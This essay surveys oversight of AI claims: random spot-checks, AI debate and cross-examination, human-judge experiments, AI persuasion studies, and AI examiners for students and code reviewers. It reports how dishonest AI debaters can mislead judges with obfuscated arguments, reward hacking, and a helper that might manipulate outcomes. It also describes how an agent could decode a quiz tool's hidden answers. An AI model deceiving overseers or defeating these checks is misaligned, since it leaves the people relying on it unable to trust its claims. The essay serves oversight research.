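The paper's main example shows how much work this protection can take. An AI draws up a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts, but one speaker, Lee, gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. The organiser has a complete list of requirements, such as that Lee's sessions must not overlap, and picks one at random in each round. She then asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If she picks the requirement about Lee and compares the times correctly, she will find the conflict whatever the AI replies.

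Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them. A random check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the conflict, so q is 0.95. If the organiser makes no mistakes and draws from the full list every time, she needs 59 rounds to bring the risk of accepting the schedule below 5%, since 0.95<sup>59</sup> is 4.8%. Reading the whole list once would take 20 checks and certainly find the conflict.

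Human error increases the number of checks needed. If she performs only 90% of the checks properly, she needs 66 random rounds. A single reading of the whole list would no longer be enough, because she would overlook the conflict 10% of the time. Reading it twice would cut that to 1%, provided that her mistakes in the two readings are independent. Two readings take 40 checks, which is still fewer than 66.

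A longer list of requirements takes more rounds to check. If only one requirement fails, catching it with random checks that allow repeats takes about three times as many rounds as there are requirements. In the paper's version, with 100 requirements and an organiser who is 90% reliable, it takes 332 rounds. If she bases four out of five questions on the conversation and picks only the fifth at random, it takes 1,663. Her follow-up questions may well be better than random ones, but the proof does not count them because the AI's replies influence which ones she asks.

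### Making a lie easier to hit

Random checks are much more useful when a false claim causes many of them to fail. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an AI that claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers, A and B, to get a third table, C. The overseer picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with the same list multiplied by C. If C contains even one wrong entry, at least half of all such lists give two different results. Five checks therefore reduce the chance of missing an error to at most about 3%, however large the tables are.

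The reason is that each check mixes many entries together, so one wrong entry has a good chance of affecting it. The same idea might improve comprehension checks. Suppose a command affects 20 cloud resources and the explainer has lied about one of them. If the examiner asks about one resource at random, it will ask about that one 5% of the time. If it instead forms a random group, giving each resource a 50% chance of inclusion, and asks how many in the group will survive, the group will include that resource half the time and the engineer's count will then be off by one. Five such questions, each about a new random group, would expose the lie about 97% of the time. A short script could supply the true counts.

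This has drawbacks. Counting ten resources from memory is harder than answering yes or no, so more of the engineer's wrong answers would be her own slips. The method also works only for facts that a program can look up and count. And if a script can produce the true list, the organisation could show it to the engineer before she decides and use the exam to make sure she had read it.

### The human part of the proof

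The guarantee depends on a reliable minimum for c, the chance that the person performs a check properly. An average from past reviews is not enough, because a dishonest AI can change the conditions of the review. It could give accurate replies in a form that makes mistakes more likely, for example by stating one of Lee's sessions in local time and the other in the time zone of the conference's head office. Zhang and colleagues require the minimum to hold even then.

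Mistakes can also make an honest explainer fail. A true claim has to pass every round, so each extra round gives the overseer another chance to reject it by accident. In the example of the tables, suppose the AI's replies and the overseer's checks are each 99% reliable. After four checks, the risk of accepting a false result could still be 6.5%. After five, it is at most 3.3%, and the overseer will accept a correct result at least 90% of the time. After six, the proof no longer guarantees that 90% acceptance rate. If the organiser with 20 requirements were 99% reliable, she would need 60 random rounds, and the proof would guarantee only a 55% chance that a correct schedule passed them all.

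Dividing a claim into small checks can still be better than one complete check if people make fewer mistakes on small tasks. In one of the paper's calculations, a person who multiplies out both tables in full could accept a false result 6.2% of the time, while five small checks reduce this to 3.3%. Both figures depend on assumed error rates, however. Halving the assumed mental load of the full check lowers its risk to 3.4%, which removes most of the advantage of small checks.

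The paper's simulations used language models on both sides instead of people, so they do not provide the missing numbers. In one simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it before deciding whether to accept them. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. When Sonnet also had instructions to keep up a convincing defence against a smaller model, Haiku accepted 9.1%, although a difference that small could easily be chance.

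On a harder set of questions, where Sonnet was giving its own answers, Haiku did much worse. It accepted without change 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers but only 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no sign that an answer was correct. Haiku could question Sonnet in any way and did not follow the procedure that the proof requires, so these rates provide little evidence about the guarantee.

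Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment that would give three groups of people the same total time. One group would do a complete review, another would do a series of small checks on evidence supplied in advance, and the third would do the same checks with evidence supplied on request. To learn what happens with a dishonest explainer, the experiment would also need to give some participants in each group an AI that tries to make their checks go wrong without saying anything false.

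## Can debate and cross-examination expose a misleading explanation?

An organiser who checks a conference schedule at random may need 59 rounds to be fairly sure of finding a single conflict. A second AI that had read the whole schedule could point directly to the conflict. Debate gives it a reason to do so, because it wins if it convinces the overseer, who acts as judge, that the explainer is wrong. Nobody has to prepare an answer key, because the two AIs present the evidence and the overseer decides which AI the evidence supports.

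In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the AI that gave the most useful true information, and one side's win is the other's loss. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say experiments would have to test this assumption in each setting.

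"AI safety via debate" includes an example in which Alice tells a traveller to go to Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because the debate follows only one branch of the enormous tree of relevant points and counterpoints. If both sides always choose their strongest reply, the result on that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't tell which opening move is best, but can count the score after two experts have played the game out.

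The judge therefore needs to understand only the point still in dispute at the end. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that submits a large change to a program and an opponent that claims one function will return a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step. The opponent disputes a single step, which calls a library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up a version number. A debate in Grigorev's case would have narrowed to whether Terraform was reading the old state file, which he could have checked himself.

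The last step of a debate has to be something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues note that two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. The opponent also has to know about the flaw, so two copies of a model that share a mistaken belief won't dispute it.

### What happened when people tried it

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues tested debate with people in place of the AIs. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but mislead most readers. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a wrong one by any means available.

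Free-form debates fell well short of the team's target of more than 90% correct verdicts within ten minutes. Even bright, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. In one exchange about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The opponent asked what "the density varying" meant and added another question, which diverted the discussion. Some dishonest debaters broke the problem down in a misleading way, then made only true statements within that framework.

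The team responded with a fixed structure, which they called recursion. Each side supports its answer with two to four short claims, and the other side objects to some of them. One disputed claim becomes the topic of the next round, and the last round decides the whole debate. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When challenged, the debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, and then that there are two between 5 and 10, so the judge only has to check a few numbers.

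The phrase "between 5 and 10" is ambiguous because it may or may not include 5. If it does, the range contains two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice to reach a total of five. If it does not, 7 is the only prime in the range. The dishonest debater can use whichever meaning suits the part of the argument under attack. Recursion made this problem worse because a short claim is easier to reinterpret out of context.

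### Cross-examining the melting ice

Another of the team's puzzles is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. It stays the same. The floating cube displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the melted ice fills exactly the space that the submerged part of the cube had taken up.

A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. This is hard to refute because "the iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice and the trapped air together. If the ice weighs 900 grams, it displaces 900 cubic centimetres of water throughout. At first, perhaps 600 of those are ice below the waterline and 300 are trapped air. Once water has replaced the air, all 900 are ice. The ice alone displaces more than before, but the total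 has not changed. If the honest debater disputes the increase in displacement, the opponent can claim to have meant the ice alone, and if the honest debater disputes the spill, the opponent can claim to have meant the ice and air together. A judge who has just learned the word "displacement" will struggle to notice the switch.

Cross-examination is meant to prevent this. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the claim, before it knew which part would be attacked. Here the question is whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice.

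- If the copy answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the conclusion. More submerged ice does not mean more displaced water, because the air that was taking up space has gone.
- If the copy answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking.
- If the copy refuses to choose, the honest debater rephrases the question and, if that fails, shows the judge the evasion.

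If the opponent later switches to the other meaning, the honest debater can quote the copy's answer. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes almost none of the judge's time.

The rules let a debater ask a question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show. If the copies give a revealing answer 20% of the time, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one. But the same rule can hurt an honest debater. A debater who misspeaks 2% of the time has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in ten answers, and a dishonest opponent would quote the slip.

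With human debaters, the team had to imitate copying, for example by keeping out of the room a teammate who would later answer for the debater. With language models, it is easy to restart a copy from an earlier point in a conversation. A second AI could have asked a copy of Claude, taken just after it proposed the destroy command, to list what the command would delete. If Claude sincerely believed that only the duplicates would go, every copy would presumably have said so, and the second AI would have found no inconsistency. But it could still have checked the list against the state file.

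### What cross-examination adds in theory

Irving and colleagues studied which problems debate could settle for a judge who can only do fast calculations. A judge who listens to one AI can settle problems whose answers are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation takes an astronomical number of steps.

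Suppose one debater lies about the result of an enormous calculation. The opponent asks for its state halfway through. Either the first half or the second half must contain an error, so the opponent picks the bad half and asks for the state halfway through that. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, until the judge has to check only one.

This works as long as the debaters can describe the halfway state in the space they have. If they can't, the liar can describe it vaguely and fill in the details later, as with the iceberg. Barnes and colleagues found that cross-examination extends debate to a larger class of problems, NEXP, whose solutions have proofs too long to write out for the judge. Cross-examination forces the liar to settle the details of the whole argument from the start, because the opponent can ask a copy of the liar about any of them.

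Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that training might be unstable, because a debater would do best to be unpredictable to its opponent but predictable to its own copies, and all of them are the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players. Partners lose if they make different moves, and they have no private way to agree on one.

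### Flaws that neither side can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter a great deal. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often build arguments in which both sides knew the conclusion was wrong but neither could find the error. They called these obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it has smaller prime factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false. But an honest debater who could always tell which one, however often the opponent split the range again, could find the factors, which is extremely hard for a number this large.

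Barnes and Christiano accept that a judge might not be fooled by this example, because factoring is famously difficult. They had more trouble with the physics puzzles. There, the dishonest debater assumes a relevant claim that has about an even chance of being true even if the overall answer is wrong, then builds on it. After doing this enough times, the debater has many plausible assumptions, some of them false, that can be used to support almost anything.

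Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is wrong. Each round of debate narrows the argument to half of the remaining steps. An opponent who doesn't know where the error is can only choose a half at random, so the chance of reaching the error after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. Debate is then hardly better than checking one step at random. If the opponent misses the error, the judge inspects a sound step and rules for the liar. The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because a true conclusion may need one too, and a dishonest opponent can always say that there is probably a mistake somewhere.

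This greatly weakens the theoretical promise. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They add that experts are often right to be 90% sure of something even when they cannot write out a case that a layperson could verify step by step. An AI reviewing a database migration plan might likewise have good reason to distrust it, having seen many similar plans fail, but still lose the debate because it cannot name the faulty step.

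One reply is to make the debaters write out the complete argument in a form people can judge. Brown-Cohen helped design such a protocol in 2024, but it gives up the main advantage of recursion, that nobody has to write out the whole argument. Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, keeps the recursion and changes what the opponent has to do.

In this version, the prover breaks its claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives each a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then has to pick a probability it says is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim. If the prover can't find a wrong probability, the estimator wins.

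Suppose a plan is safe only if ten independent claims about it are all true. An estimator that suspects a hidden bug might give each claim a 90% chance of being true, which makes the plan only 35% likely to be safe. A prover that doesn't know where its own bug is can't reliably say which of the ten estimates is wrong, so a prover that relies on an obfuscated argument loses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing, but some correct arguments also lose. An honest prover is sure of winning only if it can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion would hold under small changes in the probabilities. In the software example, the prover would need enough overlapping tests that the code still looked sound even if the estimator doubted each one a little. The first version of the main theorem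 defined stability incorrectly, an error that three of the researchers found and corrected.

In the first full trial, described in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the two roles on long reading tasks with checkable answers. Discouragingly, they report misaligned incentives, even though they designed the rewards to match the theory.

### How well human judges do

None of these proofs shows how often a real person will choose the correct answer. To measure that, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, and assign the consultant the wrong answer to argue for half the time. Zhang and colleagues note that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in a situation similar to consultancy. Four experiments have compared debate and consultancy with human judges.

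| Experiment | Who argued | Subject | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People, mostly competitive debaters | A story the judge had not read | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | A story the judge had not read | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | Claims about COVID-19 | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Little-known science and technology | 58% | 49% |

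Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave debaters a science-fiction story and let them show the judge short passages from it. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest side had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of those after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the evidence. More skilled debaters might avoid such oversights, but more skilled consultants would presumably obscure the evidence more often. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, the researchers found no difference between the two methods.

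Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find a difference with AI debaters. They also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. In debates, this helped the debater arguing for the correct answer more than the one arguing for the wrong answer, so AI judges became more accurate. In consultancies, where there was no opponent to reply, it made them less accurate.

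Judges in these two experiments knew nothing about the stories beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about it and 34 sceptics, who judged specific claims before and after talking to the AIs. Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged at about 60%.

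The average for consultancy hides many changes of judgment, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it about half the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Among people with mainstream views, 23% of all consultancies turned a correct judgment into a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates. For sceptics, debate's advantage in accuracy was under five percentage points and not statistically significant.

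Carro and colleagues made the task harder by choosing topics on which about half the judges would start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy did not raise it. Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain than the gain from debate, because the percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people. By a simple calculation, chance alone would produce the nine-point gap in their final accuracy roughly a quarter of the time.

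Pooling verdicts helped a little more. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' decisions and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy reached 65%. Letting judges talk to each other after the debate added nothing. An organisation that wants several people to approve a plan might therefore do better to collect their votes before they confer.

Accuracy in the table falls as the evidence becomes harder for the judge to check. In both experiments with stories, software marked genuine quotations, so the judge could be certain that the quoted words appeared in the story. The COVID-19 debaters cited sources, and the debaters in the newest experiment had no special access to the truth. The experiments also differed in many other ways, including their judges, so this pattern is only suggestive. But it is a reason to use debate for decisions like Grigorev's, where a program could display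 verified lines from the state file next to each AI's argument.

### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

A consultant that is wrong half the time is much worse than most AI systems that people consult. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this problem by not forcing anyone to argue for a falsehood. It pairs an AI's own answer with a critic, and compares that setup with the answer alone and with the answer defended by a consultant.

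A harder test for debate is whether it helps people do better than they would by believing an AI that is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could consult an AI that they knew was right most of the time, and its own answers were correct 75% of the time. Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. They finished with 73% correct, compared with 69% for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved, and neither was more accurate than the AI.

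The arguments did help when the AI's answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. People who had read both sides moved less towards the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they caught more of its errors but gained less from its correct answers. That could be a worthwhile trade for an overseer whose job is to stop a bad command. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

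### When the debaters are better persuaders than people

Most of these debaters were older models, and newer models are more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with crowd workers, professional fundraisers and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. Elite debaters shifted people's views on British policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to an unrelated chat. The AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a fundraiser by about 7 pence.

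The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how fast. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims.

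People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether listeners thought a speaker had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the speaker's claims that were inaccurate. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. This is felt understanding without tested understanding, and it suggests that an overseer's sense of having learned from an explainer is a poor guide to whether the explainer told the truth.

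These conversations had one persuader and no opponent, so they are closer to consultancy than to debate. An opponent of equal skill could point out the false claims, but refuting a claim usually takes longer than making it. If an explainer makes 37 claims, the AI's average per conversation, an opponent with the same number of words can answer only a few of them. Word limits and recursion on a single disputed claim would remove much of the advantage of making many claims. These rules may matter more with today's models than they did in 2019.

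### Has the judge understood anything?

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about using debate to supervise AI, the speaker hopes that for each answer people rely on, a person will have fully understood why it is correct. But in the library version example, the judge can reach the right verdict without understanding the rest of the program, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this an advantage.

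That judge knows one fact and infers that a capable opponent looked for the most damaging flaw and this was the best it could find. If the opponent is strong and wants to win, that inference is a good reason to trust the verdict, but it would not help the judge answer questions about any other part of the program. Carro and colleagues asked some judges related questions, and the results gave no clear evidence of wider understanding either.

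For training, this may not matter. Irving and colleagues expected that a trained AI would usually give its answer without a debate, so the overseer would be relying on the training. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives some support for this. When the researchers trained a model on mathematics using another AI's verdicts as the reward, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. However, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat consultancy only when the AI judge was above a certain level of ability.

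An overseer who has to approve a particular plan may also have to notice later that it is going wrong, or decide what to do when circumstances change, and one correct verdict doesn't prepare them for that.

### Letting a debater question the judge

A debater could help by asking the judge questions. Michael and colleagues used a similar setup, in which judges wrote comments after each round and gave a probability for each answer, and both debaters could see and respond to these. A third of the judges' mistakes came when they ended the session too early, either after a single round or just after changing their minds, which left the debaters no chance to correct the judge's final reasoning. A rule that let each side ask one last question, such as "What do you think the command will delete?", might have caught some of these errors.

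Competition between debaters should make it useful to question the judge about what they have understood. A misunderstanding that affects the verdict hurts one side, which gives that side a reason to expose it. Student-teacher questioning lacks this protection, because a dishonest explainer has no reason to correct a mistake that suits it. A debater could also use the judge's replies to find and exploit the judge's confusion, so the opponent should see every reply and have time to respond. Nobody seems to have tested whether the benefit outweighs this risk.

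Even then, neither debater would gain by correcting a misunderstanding that did not affect the verdict. In the holiday debate, for example, Bob has no reason to mention the passport problem unless Alice does, because it only weakens his case. If she doesn't, the traveller may choose Bali, which could well be right, without learning that they need to order an expedited passport.

### Rewarding the helper for what the person can predict

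A forum contributor used this example in July 2020 to argue for splitting debate into two systems. An option generator would propose solutions that the person is likely to choose, ideally without any way of influencing their values. An epistemic helper would help the person think about the options and would not benefit from any particular choice. In Grigorev's case, the option generator might have proposed the destroy command, and the helper would have tried to show him what the command would do.

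It is hard to decide how to reward the helper. If people rate how insightful it was, it will learn to make them feel helped, and the persuasion experiments suggest that false claims can do that as well as true ones. The contributor suggested testing instead whether the person has become better at predicting events or solving problems, and the proposal refers to Armstrong's exam as a related idea. A helper rewarded for the accuracy of Grigorev's predictions would have had a reason to tell him about the state file even if no opponent raised it.

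A commenter objected that the helper would have an incentive to manipulate which predictions people make and how those predictions turn out. The helper might encourage an engineer to predict easy things, such as whether a server will still be running in five minutes, rather than harder things. The contributor agreed, but thought that making the world more predictable would often be much harder for the helper than teaching the person to predict it.

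Under Armstrong's random draw, neither the helper nor the engineer would choose the questions. But a helper with access to the company's systems could still influence the answers. If the engineer had predicted that a server would fail overnight, the helper could earn its reward by shutting the server down.

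## How well do AI examiners test people today?

Nobody seems to have built Armstrong's exam as he described it. But universities and programmers have built simpler AI examiners, mostly to check whether people understand work that an AI may have done for them. Several of these examiners read the work itself, so their questions do not depend on what the explainer told the overseer.

### A spoken exam at New York University

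At New York University's business school, students on a course about managing AI products were handing in thoughtful project reports, but many could not explain a single decision from them in class. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, describe the oral exam they built in response. In its second term it worked like this:

1. Before the call, a program gave the examiner a summary of the student's project and drew one of eight case studies at random.
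2. One AI agent greeted the student and checked who they were, a second asked about the project, and a third asked about the case study.
3. The agents based their follow-up questions on the student's answers. For example, a student who named a measure of success might have to say what could get worse if the team pursued it too hard.
4. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 each read the transcript and gave a score from 0 to 4 on five criteria, with quotations as evidence.
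5. Each model read the other two assessments, without knowing which models had written them, and revised or defended its own.
6. Claude combined the results into a final grade, and a person checked any exam on which the models still disagreed by more than a set amount. This happened for one student out of 37.

The random draw in the first step replaced a failed instruction. The first group's examiner was prompted to pick a case at random from a list, but it picked the house-buying business of Zillow, a property website, in six of seven exams. After the researchers removed that case, it picked predictive policing in 14 of the next 22. A student who heard about this could have prepared for just one case, and an explainer rewarded for exam results could exploit the same pattern. An ordinary program would therefore have to make Armstrong's random draw.

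Students in the first group also complained that the examiner asked several questions at once and interrupted their silences with "Are you there?" It spoke in a professor's cloned voice, which one student wanted to be "less mean". For the second group, the researchers chose a calmer voice and added a program that detects multiple questions and makes the model ask only one. They also had the examiner wait 15 seconds instead of five before breaking a silence, but students still complained of interruptions.

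| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Students examined | 36 | 37 |
| Average length of the exam | 22 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Examiner's turns that contained several questions | 31% | 11% |
| Students who agreed that it tested their actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| Students who thought it measured understanding better than a written exam | 20% | 22% |
| Students who thought it measured understanding worse than a written exam | 50% | 41% |
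| Students who found it more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |

When the survey asked students to compare the new format with the written exam, far more favoured the written exam. The university's student newspaper, WSN, reported that 70% of students thought the new format "better assessed" their comprehension, but that figure comes from a question that didn't ask them to compare the two.

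Grading the first 36 exams cost $10.30, and the voice required a $99 monthly subscription. NYU Stern now offers the exam to instructors elsewhere through its site, *Viva*. According to the site, more than 1,000 students have taken the exam. By default, instructors now decide when to release each grade, whether or not the models agree on it.

### Examiners that read the work

The New York examiner had only a summary of each project, so it could not ask about a particular slide or figure. In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) gave an AI examiner at Bar-Ilan University in Israel the code each student had submitted. Over a term, it examined all 247 students on an operating systems course in 546 sittings, which cost an average of no more than $1.37 each in model fees. Students could use AI to write the code, and their grade did not depend on whether they had.

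In each sitting, a student had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions, with the code on the screen. Before the exam, the system generated a pool of topics for the exercise, and staff removed about 15% of them, including any that a student could answer from the instructions alone. During the exam, an ordinary program gave the examiner a few of these topics, and the examiner turned one into a question about specific lines of the code. The next question was harder if the student answered well and easier if they answered poorly.

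In one exam, the examiner asked why the function that received signals did nothing and a separate function printed the results. The student gave sensible practical reasons but missed the technical one, that printing from inside a function that receives signals is unsafe. The examiner gave the answer 3 out of 5, the score for someone who can say what the code does but not fully why.

The examiner could also change the conditions, for example by asking what the code would do with a different input. If it noticed a flaw, it could ask about that instead of the planned topic. An overseer would probably find this especially useful. A question such as "Why does this command use the old state file?" might have made Grigorev stop, whatever he answered.

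Two other AIs did the final marking, one judging the code without seeing the exam and the other judging the exam transcript without opening the code. Sarne and colleagues separated the two tasks so that students would not get credit for understanding code just because it was tidy. But the exam marker sees only the lines of code the examiner quoted. If a student says something false about another part of the program, the marker has to rely on the examiner to have noticed.

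Two prototypes also read the submitted work, but neither has had a real trial. Church, Drake and Harris (2025), in *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education*, prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask four or five questions about an essay and then rate its confidence that the student had written it. In their one transcript, Drake defends an essay from his time at Oxford, and the model gave a 95% confidence rating that he wrote it. They did not test it on anyone falsely claiming to have written an essay. Authorship is also the wrong thing to test in an overseer, who usually has not written the plan and does not need to have written it.

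*Chatbot-Based Assessment of Code Understanding in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (Frankford, Cikalleshi and Breu, 2026) proposes basing the questions on what a program does when it runs. A student would first choose an answer about the code's behaviour and then explain the choice. The right choice would earn 20 points out of 100, and the rest would depend on how closely the explanation matched a reference answer. If that reference came from running the program, it would depend much less on any model's output. The prototype does not yet include automated code testing, and the researchers have not used it in a class or compared its marks with a human examiner's.

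### Quizzes that hold up a code change

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code in a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed so that someone can review and approve the change. Two tools add a quiz to this step. *PR Quiz*, by dkamm, quizzes people who review code written by AI agents. *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*, by IslandBytes, describes Commit Comprehension Gate, which IslandBytes built because programmers were approving changes "on autopilot".

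| | PR Quiz | Commit Comprehension Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the quiz | The reviewer who has just approved the change | The author of the change |
| How it gets its questions | An OpenAI model writes multiple-choice questions about the pull request | Claude writes three multiple-choice questions about the changed lines |
| Attempts allowed | Three by default, within ten minutes | Unlimited |
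| Where the quiz is kept | On a temporary web server that runs only for the quiz | In a comment on the pull request, with the answers hidden |

Commit Comprehension Gate stores its answers in a pull request comment to avoid needing a database. They do not appear on the page, but the tool only encodes them instead of encrypting them, so anyone who opens the comment's source can decode them in seconds. An AI agent with access to the pull request could do the same, and the agent that wrote the code could then tell its user which answers to give.

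An author could pass even without the hidden answers by guessing repeatedly, because the questions stay the same until someone changes the code again. If each question has four options, there are only 64 possible sets of answers. The tool checks that replies come from the author's account, so a colleague can't answer from their own, but an agent acting through the author's account would presumably pass that check.

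PR Quiz's limit of three attempts makes guessing harder, although a team can remove the limit. Neither tool can stop someone from pasting the questions into a chatbot. Bar-Ilan had students take the exam on locked-down computers in a room with cameras. Few software teams would accept those conditions for a routine code change.

Repeated attempts can raise scores even in a well-guarded exam. Bar-Ilan students who were unhappy with a grade could ask to retake the exam, and the last result counted. In 58 such cases, the score typically rose by 11 points from the first sitting to the last. Some students may have learned more in between, but people also tend to retake an exam after an unluckily low score, and their next score would usually be higher even if they had learned nothing new.

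### Do the questions test what matters?

Neither quiz would have helped Grigorev, who let a command run without opening a pull request. The outcome depended on which state file was on his computer, and a list of changed lines probably would not have shown that. An examiner that reads only the code may miss dangers that depend on where the code will run.

PR Quiz's default settings leave other gaps. It skips changes of fewer than 100 lines to avoid bothering people about small ones, but changing a single file name can delete the wrong database. It also ignores several kinds of automatically generated files, including lock files, which record the exact versions of other software that a program uses. A reviewer could therefore pass the quiz without noticing that a version had changed.

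Results also depend heavily on the type of question. In one study that Frankford and colleagues review, students correctly answered more than 80% of questions about the structure of code but fewer than half of those about what it does when it runs, which is mostly what an overseer needs to know. IslandBytes asked for questions about the code's logic that nobody could answer without reading the code, but neither toolmaker reports checking whether the questions cover the riskiest part of a change.

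Staff at Bar-Ilan reviewed the topics, so the questions there were probably more relevant. But three questions leave most of a program untested, and a single overall score can hide a serious misunderstanding. One student scored 69 on the exam despite failing to explain the statement that ended a loop in their own script and insisting that the loop kept running. That may be a reasonable mark for a university course, but an overseer with the same false belief about a loop that deletes files should not approve the code. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's separate limit on "ridiculous" answers would be a better rule for overseers.

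An examiner that reads the work itself can catch a false explanation. If Claude Code had told its user that a script only removed duplicates, a second AI could read the script, ask the user what else it removes, and check the answer against the script instead of Claude Code's explanation.

The protection is weaker if the second AI misreads the code in the same way as the first, as two copies of one model might. Frankford and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 made the kinds of mistakes novice programmers make when tracing how a program would run, though newer models are much better at this. Commit Comprehension Gate uses Claude, so its check is less independent when the team's code also comes from Claude.

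### Are the grades right?

In New York, the three models disagreed a good deal at first. Gemini gave the first group of students an average of 16.3 points out of 20, while Claude gave 13.0. All three models gave the same score on a criterion 29% of the time, rising to 74% after they had read one another's assessments. For the second group, the rate of agreement rose from 49% to 86%.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models may have just moved their scores towards one another's. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the models mostly responded to evidence, since the models quoted the transcript to justify changing some scores and keeping others, but the researchers cannot rule out that the scores just converged. If humans audit scores only when the models disagree, they will miss any mistake that all the models share.

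The course's instructor and teaching assistant graded the first 36 exams themselves. The instructor's grades were close to those of Gemini, the most lenient of the three models, but he accepted most of the stricter models' lower scores after reading their evidence. He may have been right to, since he knew which topics he had taught badly and had perhaps graded those more leniently. But his revised grades are not an independent check on the models, because their evidence led him to make the changes.

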